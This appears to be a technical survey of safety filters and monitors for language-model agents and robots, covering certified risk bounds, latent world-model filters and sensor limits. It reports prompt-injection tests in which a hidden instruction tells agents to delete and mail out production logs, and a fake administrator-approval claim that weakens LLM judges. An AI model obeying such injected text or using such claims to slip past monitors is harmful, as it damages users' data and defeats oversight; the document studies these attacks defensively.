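A language model chooses its next action based on the whole transcript, which keeps growing and hardly ever repeats. That makes it hard to collect statistics on transcripts, so Baheri and Wei reduce the transcript to a few predicates, yes-or-no facts that an engineer selects for the application. Their file-system test has four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation for its change, and has already issued a destructive call. Four predicates have at most 16 combinations, and each combination counts as one state.

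They also reduce the actions to a short list of tool-call types, such as reading or deleting. If it matters which file the agent deletes, the designer has to split that action in two or add a predicate. The list always includes halting, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The filter is then just a table of the actions permitted in each state, and halting is always permitted.

The method needs four assumptions:

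- **The predicates suffice.** Given the current predicates and the next action, nothing else in the transcript helps to predict the next state.
- **Harm is irreversible.** A system that enters the failure set stays there.
- **Stopping is safe.** The agent can halt from any state outside the failure set without causing harm.
- **The environment responds to every model in the same way.** A file system does, but a website that treats some agents differently doesn't.

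Assuming irreversibility mostly simplifies the calculation. Assuming that the agent can stop safely is more restrictive, since halting a database migration halfway could leave a shop offline, and a car on a motorway can't halt at all. But most of the difficulty comes from assuming that the predicates are enough to describe the agent's world.

### Learning the probabilities from logs

If the probability of each outcome were known, the highest risk that any agent could cause would follow from one equation:

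risk(s, j) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, j − 1)

Here risk(s, j) is the probability of harm within the next j actions, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk is 1 in the failure set and 0 after halting. The equation resembles the classical one for V, except that the maximum picks the most dangerous action the filter would allow instead of the best action available to the controller. An agent that uses the whole transcript can't exceed this risk, because the predicates already contain everything that affects the outcome.

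The probabilities have to come from logs of earlier runs, where the number of samples can depend on the results. For example, an agent may stop using a tool as soon as it misfires. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number of samples for each pair of state and action before looking at the logs, and use exactly that many. If a pair has too few samples, the filter assumes nothing about its probabilities.

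For the other pairs, they calculate how far the true probabilities can be from the observed frequencies:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) · N/δ ) )

where n is the number of samples for the pair, k is the number of possible outcomes, N is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong for any pair. With 4,000 samples, two outcomes, 96 pairs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 3,840, or about 8.25, and β is √(8.25/2,000), or about 0.064. This is a limit on the sum of the errors in both probabilities, so each can be wrong by at most half of it, or 3.2 percentage points.

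The calculation then uses the worst probabilities within that range, moving 3.2 percentage points from the safer outcome to the riskier one. If an action caused harm 1% of the time in the logs, the filter uses 4.2%. If harm is possible but never occurred in the 4,000 samples, the filter still uses 3.2%, and the probability of harm over ten repetitions of the action could be as high as 28%.

To get a risk near zero, the designer therefore has to state that certain outcomes can't happen, by listing the possible outcomes of each action in advance. Adding extra outcomes only makes the filter more cautious, but leaving out a possible one invalidates the guarantee.

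### A certificate for every agent

The procedure starts with a filter that permits everything and removes actions until the risk from the starting state is within a chosen budget. It prioritizes removals that greatly reduce the risk and barely affect a competent agent, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. If it can't meet the budget any other way, it permits only halting, which is safe but useless.

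The theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence when δ = 0.05, that every agent behind the finished filter has at most the calculated probability of causing harm. The remaining 5% allows for the chance that an unlucky set of logs makes the ranges wrong. The same logs can be used to design and certify the filter, because the ranges don't depend on which actions the filter permits.

Baheri and Wei first tested this on a 7 × 7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. An agent had to cross from corner to corner around a forbidden block, with a 16% chance of slipping at each move. With 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 10%, the filter had a certified risk of 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, and an adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted action entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. Without a filter, the worst agent would enter it almost every time.

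They then repeated the procedure with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes. The true risk was below the certified risk every time, usually by a wide margin. With 12,000 runs, the true risk averaged 0.8% and the certified risk 7.4%. Because of this caution, the filter in the first test forbade half of all state-action pairs, about twice as many as it would have if it could have used every logged sample.

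### Seven agents in a file system

The second environment is a simulated file system where the agent has to make an authorised change to production files. The agent can do harm by getting write permission for those files before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from a scripted agent that never followed either of these sequences.

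The researchers built five filters from the same logs, with a risk budget of 5% over ten actions. A competent agent succeeded in 99% of runs with each of them, but they differed greatly against an adversary:

| Filter | Certified risk | Adversary's risk | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
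| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Uses the worst case within the error range | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The filter that used the frequencies gave harmful actions a probability of zero because they had never occurred. The worst-case filter blocked these actions because, without data, any of their listed outcomes might be possible. The worst-case filter forbade only about four of the 96 pairs.

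Next, the researchers put language models behind the worst-case filter without changing it. They used three small Qwen2.5 models, each at two randomness settings (temperatures), and the scripted agent. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked an action, the model could try again, up to three times in a row. These are five of the seven agents:

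| Agent | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

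None of the seven agents caused harm in any of the 1,050 filtered runs. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the filter, because blocking its premature request for write permission made it get confirmation first.

These models are small and old, but that matters less here than in most agent experiments because the theorem covers the worst possible agent. The test is also easier because the researchers designed both the file system and the predicates, so they knew everything that could lead to harm. The result is good evidence that one filter can work for different models, but little evidence about whether anyone could write an adequate list of predicates for a real company's files.

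### When the list leaves something out

Baheri and Wei propose a statistical test of whether the predicates suffice. If they do, the next state should depend only on the current state and the action, not on the previous state. They checked this for every state-action pair with enough data. None of the 160 pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system failed. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, four of the seven pairs with enough data failed.

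The test can therefore show that a list is bad but not that it is good, because it covers only situations in the logs and can miss a dependence on something further back than the previous state. Looking further back soon leaves too little data to test. When the researchers also accounted for the previous action, no pair on the grid had enough samples.

They also calculate what a hidden dependence on history would cost. Suppose that two transcripts with the same predicates can have next-state probabilities that differ by up to η in total. Each action can then move at most η/2 of probability towards harm, so over T actions the risk bound grows by at most

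T · η/2

The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08. Randomly shuffling the data often produced differences of up to 0.20, so 0.08 is probably noise. But if η were 0.08, ten actions would add up to 10 × 0.08/2 = 0.4, eight times the risk budget of 0.05. Keeping the addition to 0.01 would require η to be at most 0.002, and by the formula for β, measuring probabilities that precisely would take about four million samples per pair.

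The dependence can add no more than this. If no permitted action can lead to harm, the risk stays at zero however the probabilities of the harmless outcomes change. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on the designer's list of possible outcomes.

A designer can often fix an inadequate list of predicates by adding one about the past. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Knowing whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen isn't enough to predict a violation, so the paper adds a predicate for whether the robot has been away too long. However, each new predicate can double the number of states, and the logs have to cover every relevant one. Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow over a million.

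ProbGuard estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes when it gets too low. In simulated household tasks, halting the agent at the strictest setting reduced unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, but also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%. When ProbGuard warned the agent instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% completed the task. Its probabilities describe the agent and the environment together, so a new agent requires new data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs per task, too few for their formal guarantee, and they acknowledge that even the full guarantee wouldn't cover errors caused by inadequate predicates.

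### A permission that changes between two calls

A predicate can also be true when the agent checks it but false by the time the agent acts. Suppose an agent is saving a salary report in a shared folder. Its first call shows that only the finance team can open the folder, so the predicate "access is restricted" is true. A colleague then gives the whole company access to the folder. The agent's second call saves the report there, and every employee can read it.

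The transcript before the second call is the same whether or not the colleague has changed the setting. If the filter computes its predicates from the transcript, it permits the call. The logs of earlier runs also don't show whether the setting changed, since they record only that the agent saved a report in a restricted folder. The estimated probability of a leak is then zero, and the test for missing predicates finds nothing wrong, because it compares the recorded facts only with each other.

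A designer who thinks of this case can include a leak among the possible outcomes and check the folder's real settings after each logged save. If 40 of 4,000 saves were leaks, the filter would add 3.2 percentage points to the observed rate of 1% and assume a 4.2% risk per save. One save would fit within a risk budget of 5%, but two would bring the risk to about 8%. The estimate would be wrong if leaks were more common at certain times, such as during a company reorganisation that the predicates don't record.

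Ideally, the file system should check the permission and save the report in one operation, so that nobody can change the setting in between. Security researchers call the problem of such a change "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, each with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information that could have changed since the agent read it.

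Their automatic detector found only 25% of the vulnerable call sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into one tool worked better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. With all their defences together, the share of runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one other paper on this problem, and that paper found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents.

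### Facts that need a judge

Software can look up a permission, but whether an email contains private information has to be judged. For an agent working quickly, the judge is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a filter can enforce when facts can be looked up and when they must be judged. The filter sees the proposed action, the effects of past actions, and any answers or scores from judges.

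Ray starts with the case where judges are always right. A filter should never let a violation through and never interfere with an agent that follows the rules. It can do both only if a violation becomes definite at a particular action and the filter can keep track of what the rule depends on. "Never transfer more than $1,000 a day to one person" qualifies, because the filter can add up past transfers and block the one that would exceed the limit. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't qualify, because the confirmation may never come if the filter allows the payment, and blocking the payment interferes with an agent that would have sent one.

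Even an enforceable rule can be hard to analyse. Someone who writes rules for an agent might want a program to check whether a given rule could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule if rules may use two counters that go both up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can do it for a simpler class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes spending caps and bans on sending anything after the user revokes access.

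With fallible judges, the filter has to trade missed violations against false alarms. For a single decision, the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics gives the lowest false-alarm rate that any rule using the same information can achieve at each miss rate. To keep the chance of any violation in a task of H steps to at most δ, one can calibrate the judge on known violations so that its miss rate is at most δ/H. For a 5% risk over ten steps, the judge may miss only 0.5% of violations.

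Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attacks. With a target miss rate of 5% for a single step, calibration made every judge block everything, largely because each calibration set had only 17 or 18 attacks. Even a judge that catches 18 out of 18 can be certified only for a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3%. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

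An attacker can greatly weaken the guarantee by changing the text the judge reads. If this raises the miss rate by up to m at each step, the limit on the risk over H steps rises from δ to δ + H·m. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had approved the action, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Even with a 20-point increase, the limit for a five-step task is 5% + 5 × 20% = 105%, which no longer guarantees anything because a risk can't exceed 100%.

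Filters also change what agents do next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically until a filter blocks them. After a block, one stops and the other tries something else that may also be a violation. The second agent needs more blocking, but you can't distinguish it from the first using any amount of data from unfiltered runs.

In an experiment with 949 runs per condition, a filter with a small judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%. But it blocked 78% of tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A filter with a larger judge blocked 12% of calls and reduced successful attacks to 3.2%, a drop that could have been due to chance. When Ray repeated 389 tasks with and without the small-judge filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it.

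The problem of the two agents doesn't affect Baheri and Wei's risk bound, because the bound already covers an agent that responds to a block in the most harmful way. The bound doesn't predict how useful the agent will be, so that still has to be measured with the filter running. It also has no term for a judge's mistakes. If a judge decides a predicate such as "this email contains private information", they would have to add the judge's error rate to the risk, including the effect of attacks on the judge.

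### Can anyone measure the world well enough for a proof?

This type of filter is a small example of the design that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for powerful AI systems. The world model consists of the predicates, the possible outcomes of each action and the range of probabilities consistent with the logs. The specification consists of the failure set, the risk budget and the number of actions. The verifier calculates the worst-case risk.

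Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such designs can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. Proofs apply to models, and the models of most serious threats would have to include human bodies or minds. These models would also need measurements of the starting conditions, and Dickson thinks obtaining them is often the hardest and most expensive part. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

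Dickson's other example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified part of its landing software, but their proof covered only design errors in that software and couldn't rule out a broken transistor or a bad landing. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA sequences harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

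Supporters reply that the critics ask for more than the proposal needs. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so nobody has to prove a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be vague as long as it is correct. If safety only requires a temperature below 50 degrees, the model doesn't have to predict the exact temperature. One could rule out an infectious virus by checking whether any of its proteins might let it enter a human cell, without simulating the whole body. Like most cautious models, this one would also reject some good options, such as useful gene therapies.

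Ammann is right that a guarantee doesn't need a complete description of the world. The file-system filter uses only four facts. But someone still has to know that the temperature is below 50 degrees, or that the list of possible outcomes is complete, and a vague model can be wrong too. Run-time monitoring, which Ammann also relies on, wouldn't help with the shared folder, because the agent sees nothing unusual when its colleague changes the settings. AI systems have become far better at proving theorems since this debate began, but that doesn't help the agent find out who can open the folder.

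The strength of Dickson's objection depends on whether a computer records the relevant facts. A computer stores file permissions exactly, and an agent can reread one with a single call, but whether an email will harm its recipient depends on things that no computer records. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind, recommending the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains but doubting that it can make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. An office agent that edits files and writes emails works in both kinds of domain, often within a single task.

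## Can the observations tell safe from unsafe?

A filter can't account for a fact missing from its inputs, whether because no computer records the fact or because the sensors miss it. This limit applies equally to every kind of filter and has a short proof.

### One input, two states

Suppose a photograph shows that a car is 12 m from a wall but doesn't show its speed. At 5 m/s, accelerating for the next tenth of a second is safe, because the car would then need only about 3 m to stop. At 10 m/s, the same action makes a crash unavoidable. A filter that receives only the photograph and the proposed action must make the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

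Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove this in general in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Let Φ(s) be what the filter receives when the state is s, and let r be the filter's rule, which takes Φ(s) and an action a. If two states s and s′ produce the same input, then Φ(s) = Φ(s′), and therefore

r(Φ(s), a) = r(Φ(s′), a)

If a is safe in s and harmful in s′, this single decision is wrong in one of the two states. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it covers value functions, barrier functions and classifiers, however well trained. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. A filter that rejects a with probability p wrongly blocks it in s with probability p and wrongly allows it in s′ with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 100%.

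The filter can still be safe if it rejects the action in both states, but it then also rejects the action in the state where it is safe. Missing information therefore leads to accidents, needless rejections or both, and the designer can choose the balance between them.

In a latent safety filter, either the camera or the encoder can lose information. A fiber is the set of all states that map to the same latent state. Two states that produce the same image are always in the same fiber, so telling them apart requires a different observation. An encoder can also put states with different images in the same fiber, in which case a better encoder can separate them.

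### When a history helps

A second photograph, taken a moment later, shows how far the car has moved, which gives its speed. The proof still applies, but to the whole sequence of observations. Two states are indistinguishable only if everything the filter has received so far is the same for both.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out when a history can reveal a hidden variable. Suppose the filter observes a quantity z that changes at the rate

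u + c·w

where u is the known control input and w is hidden. The filter can then calculate w as (rate of z − u)/c. If c is 1, an error of 0.1 in the measured rate causes an error of 0.1 in w. If c is 0.01, the same error causes an error of 10. If c is zero, w never affects z, and no record of z is long enough to reveal it.

The main example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but discards the cart's position and speed, which don't affect the pole's motion when there is no friction. In one run the cart started at rest in the centre, and in another 1.5 m from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latent states were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

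The world model's predictions were also perfect in both runs. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious when predicted and observed latent states disagree, so it would not have become more cautious in either run.

A permanently hidden variable does no harm if safety doesn't depend on it, and a margin can cover it if its effect on safety is limited. In one simulation by Mootz and colleagues, the filter's safety reading stays at 0.5. If the hidden variable decays at a rate of 0.8, true safety never falls below 0.1. If it decays at a rate of 0.5, true safety can fall to zero, and if it grows, true safety has no lower limit. They prove that in this last case no function of the latent state can guarantee safety.

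### Heat that an ordinary camera can't see

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what latent safety filters do when the crucial variable is hidden. They began with a simulated vehicle that heats up on a round hot plate, cools down off it, and fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An infrared image shows the heat directly. In the ordinary colour image, a vehicle that has overheated looks burnt only after it leaves the plate.

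One filter learned from colour images alone and another from both colour and infrared images, each using 4,000 recorded runs of random driving. The filter with infrared images learned to accelerate off the plate before the vehicle overheated. The filter with only colour images learned to stop on the plate. In its training data, signs of failure appeared when a vehicle left the plate, so stopping there avoided images of a burnt vehicle, even though the vehicle still overheated.

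The vehicles started the training runs with random amounts of heat, so the same history of images could belong to a cool vehicle or a very hot one. The history could have helped if every vehicle had started cold, because its heat would have depended only on how long it had been on the plate.

The researchers then repeated the test with a real robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hot plate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. The arm's controller never moved the pan on its own, so the filter had to lift it. The filter did so in all 20 trials with colour and infrared images, but in only three of 20 with colour images alone.

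### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run on recorded data. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the observation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains with it. The difference is the mutual information. Dividing it by H(Y) gives

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

which is the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. It is 0 for a useless observation and 1 for one that always settles the question. To estimate it, they train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measure how well its probabilities fit the labels of new recordings.

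They also applied the test to a third task, in which an arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and the arm must not spill any. The extra sensor is a touch sensor on the gripper, which can help tell a full bottle from an empty one.

| Task | Colour camera | Extra sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle (infrared) | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Wax (infrared) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
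| Rice (touch) | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

The numbers for the wax clearly show that the colour camera isn't good enough. Ordinary accuracy, which was 87% with colour images and 97% with infrared, is much less informative because most of the recorded moments were safe. If 90% of them were, a classifier that always answered "safe" would be right 90% of the time.

A low score can mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder discarded it, or that the simple classifier failed to find it. Running the same test with a stronger classifier on the original images would help distinguish these cases.

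A high score can also be misleading. The camera scores 0.96 because it can see rice on the plate, but by then it is too late to prevent the failure. When Kim and colleagues had the arm pour from a full bottle 50 times, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% just before it happened in more than half of the cases. The model with touch made that mistake once. The test would be more useful for a safety filter if the label recorded whether failure was still avoidable rather than whether it had already occurred.

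The rice task also shows that a filter with less information may have to block more harmless actions to be equally safe. Using the 50 spills, the researchers set each filter's alarm threshold so that it should let through about 12% of pours that cause a spill. The filter with touch then intervened when the predicted probability of a spill reached 24%, and the camera-only filter at 2%. In new trials, both let through 14% of pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours, while the camera-only filter allowed only 18% because of its lower threshold.

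### Training with a sensor the robot won't have

An infrared camera may be affordable in a laboratory but not on every robot. Kim and colleagues therefore trained another world model for the wax task. It received only colour images but learned to reconstruct both the colour image and the matching infrared image, so it needed the infrared camera only during training.

The filter based on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual information score was still 0.15, no better than before, as expected, since extra training can't add temperature information to a colour image. The training had improved the model's predictions of what actions do, particularly that lifting the pan prevents overheating while leaving it on the plate doesn't.

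Without an infrared camera, the filter still couldn't time the lift reliably. It lifted the pan at an average of about 67 °C, with a standard deviation of about 4 °C. With the camera, the average was about 71 °C and the standard deviation 1.5 °C. (These figures are converted from image brightness.) The filter without infrared therefore usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary, but a lift one standard deviation later than average would have come within half a degree of the limit.

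This remedy is useful when one action is safe in every state that the filter can't tell apart, and acting early does little harm. Lifting a pan of wax meets both conditions. The remedy would help much less if lifting the pan too early ruined the dish.

### How many safe actions an encoder wastes

The argument about indistinguishable states shows that errors will occur, but not how many. In practice, one can't count them by searching a robot's logs for cases with the same latent state and action but different outcomes, because latent states and actions are lists of continuous numbers and no two recordings match exactly. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latent states and actions into cells. They label a recorded action as a hazard if the fallback policy could no longer prevent a failure after it, and as safe otherwise.

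Suppose the recordings fall into three cells, and the filter makes one decision for each cell:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision if the filter may accept no recorded hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 40 | 2 | Reject |
| C | 0 | 8 | Reject |

To avoid the two hazards in cell B, the filter must also reject the 40 safe actions there. The share of safe actions rejected, 40 of 130 or about 31%, is called the overlap. It is the smallest share that a filter making one decision per cell can reject without accepting a recorded hazard, because the filter must reject every cell that contains one and does not need to reject any others. If the designer tolerated the two hazards in cell B, the filter could accept every safe action, but it would miss two of the ten hazards.

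The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Very large cells mix safe and unsafe recordings together, while cells small enough to hold one recording each would reduce the overlap to zero. The overlap is therefore useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also do better than the overlap suggests, because it can separate cases within a cell.

### Three encoders in a maze

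Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The filter receives the ball's position and velocity, along with two small camera images. A block stands somewhere in the maze, and only the images show where it is. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

The first encoder belongs to a world model trained without safety labels. The second belongs to a world model also trained to predict those labels. The third is a separate network, trained only on safety labels and used only by the filter. The researchers trained the same small classifier on each encoder and set its threshold to miss about 2% of hazards.

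They also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. In each pair, the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| Encoder | Overlap | Scene pairs judged correctly | Safe actions rejected | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
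| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filter on the ordinary world model rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore made exactly one mistake in every pair, as the proof requires. The separate encoder received the same images and told the two scenes apart in most pairs, so the images did show the block, and the world model's encoder had discarded that information.

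All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the two based on world models missed 12 to 15% of the hazards that the block caused. A filter can therefore meet a limit on its average miss rate and still miss one kind of hazard much more often.

With the separate encoder's filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended with the ball hitting the block fell from 11% to 1%. Collisions with walls occurred in 6% of episodes, more than with the other two filters (1% and 0%) but far less than with no filter (37%).

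Some of the separate encoder's advantage probably comes from its output being easier to learn from. The same kind of classifier, given the full state including the block's position, still rejected 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The full state contains at least as much information as the encoder's output, so the classifier must have made poorer use of it. The scene pairs are better evidence about what each encoder keeps, because only the block changes between the two scenes.

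### Why an encoder discards what matters

A world model can predict well while leaving out information needed for control. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* for a common type of world model, which learns to predict its own next latent state while a second training goal keeps the latent states from all becoming the same. They consider linear systems in which motion dies away in stable directions but grows in unstable ones unless a controller corrects it. If the stable part evolves on its own, an encoder can drop every unstable direction and still fully meet both training goals, because the predictions are perfect and the latent states are well spread out. No controller that relies on those latent states can stabilise the system, even with their full history.

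To fix this, they train the model to predict the actions the robot took during a short sequence from the sequence's first and last latent states. For linear systems, they prove that an encoder that does this perfectly keeps every direction the actions can affect within the sequence. In their experiments, this preserved the unstable directions and let a controller stabilise a cart and pole.

However, the world models in the maze were trained in this way and still lost information about the block. The guarantee covers only what the robot's actions can change, and pushing the ball doesn't move the block. To stay safe, a robot may need to know about an obstacle, a hot surface or a person's decision even if it can't control them.

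### Margins between latent safety and true safety

A designer might accept that the encoder loses some information and add a margin to cover the loss. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show how to carry a guarantee from latent states to true states. They count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe state shares it, and they require a margin of

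Lγ/α

where γ is the largest error in the world model's prediction of how the latent state moves, L is the steepest slope of the barrier function, and α sets how fast the barrier may fall. With the encoder that keeps only the pole, this leaves no safe latent states at all, because any angle of the pole is compatible with a cart that has already left the track.

Mootz and colleagues instead measure how much safety can vary within a fiber. For each latent state they choose a reference state and calculate how far safety can drop between it and the worst state in the same fiber. They call the largest possible drop the fiber defect, D. Suppose an encoder records that a car is 20 m from a wall but gives its speed only as "8 to 10 m/s". The distance left after a full stop is 13.6 m at 8 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s. If the reference is 8 m/s, the defect is 3.6 m. If the barrier function never overstates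 safety at the reference states, and the system starts within the permitted range, then

true safety ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

To guarantee that the true safety value stays above zero, the filter has to include both margins in its barrier function and check that the controller can still enforce it.

In an experiment with the cart and pole, Mootz and colleagues trained 30 ordinary encoders and 30 that also had to make the cart's position recoverable. Prediction error didn't show which encoders were better, and was on average somewhat larger for the position-keeping ones. The estimated defect did show this, with a median of 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for the position-keeping ones, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its end. After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 position-keeping encoders had some safe region left. None of the 29 ordinary encoders that they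 could evaluate had any left, although all 29 had kept the cart on the track in tests.

Calculating either margin requires the true state. For γ, one has to know how the real system moves from every state in the range. For D, one has to find different states that the encoder represents the same way and compare how safe they are. One can estimate both in a simulator, but not from a log of camera images. The overlap is a cruder measure, but it requires only the recorded latent states, the actions and their outcomes.

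### Which filters it affects most, and what to test

Filters that use margins or beliefs handle missing information best, because they become more cautious when a variable they include is uncertain. Like any other filter, they cannot account for a variable the designer left out, such as ice on the road.

The problem is worst for learned latent states, because the missing variable may not be represented and the filter may receive no signal that it is missing. Monitors that read a language model's internal vectors have the same weakness, and the text may also leave out the crucial fact. A short list of recorded facts discards far more than an encoder does, but the designer knows what is on the list and can add another lookup.

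Before building anything, a designer can check whether the sensors could ever be good enough. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate a ceiling on the performance of any controller with a given sensor, however much computing power it has. For a single decision, let q be the best success rate without a sensor, and let I be the mutual information between the observation and the state, in bits. The success rate p with the sensor must satisfy

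p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

If a robot without a sensor can succeed half the time, a sensor that provides 0.1 bits can't raise its success rate above about 68%. A 99% success rate would require at least 0.92 bits. Even that may not be enough, because the information could be irrelevant to the task.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) derives a tighter limit for tasks with many steps. The earlier method measures how much a sensor would reveal about an uncontrolled system, which can be in many states. A good controller keeps the system close to where it should be, which leaves less for the sensor to reveal. Both methods need a model of the system and the sensor.

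Once there is an encoder, the most direct test is to build pairs of situations that differ only in one safety-relevant fact, as in the maze, and check whether the filter's decision changes when it should. If the decision doesn't change, running the mutual information test on both the raw observations and the encoder's output helps show whether the robot needs another sensor or only another encoder. The designer needs to know the true outcomes for these tests, but the finished robot doesn't, so a borrowed infrared camera would be enough for the wax example. The paired test covers only the facts that someone thought to vary.

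## Can an agent's context and tool outputs reveal the state of the world?

A robot's designer chooses its sensors in advance and can test whether they are good enough. A language-model agent gets most facts only by calling tools, so it chooses many of its observations as it works. The information it has also depends on its context, the text the model receives at each step. In a long task, the software around the model may cut older parts of the transcript or replace them with a summary.

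Take again the shopping agent that must leave $500 in a user's account. The bank's page shows $900, but a further $300 payment would make a $200 purchase break the limit. The agent could be unaware of the payment for four different reasons:

- The payment is pending and no tool has reported it.
- The payment left the account after the agent loaded the page.
- The page is wrong, because of a fault or because an attacker has altered it.
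- A message told the agent about the payment, but the message has dropped out of the context or the agent has misread it.

The agent would act the same way in all four cases, but the remedies differ. The equivalent of a range sensor's error bound would be a limit on how far the account's true state can be from the state the agent is working with.

### Facts that no tool reported

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading app, with more than 300 tools in total. A random seed sets the applications' starting contents, such as which users exist and what permissions they have, so these details change from run to run and the agent has to look them up. Before sending a message, for example, it may have to find the recipient's ID, check whether that contact is blocked and obtain a privilege.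 At the end, a program compares the contents of the applications with the correct result, and any unwanted change counts as a failure.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55% of the 47 tasks. Volunteers with experience of such agents completed 94% using the same tools and instructions. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to agents struggling to find the right tool among hundreds, giving up too easily, and skipping essential checks of the environment out of over-confidence. Only the skipped checks concern the state of the world, so the 55% completion rate doesn't measure how often agents get that state wrong.

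An agent that skips a check in effect assumes a default state, such as an empty shopping cart. If the cart already contains a television, the agent will buy that too when it checks out.

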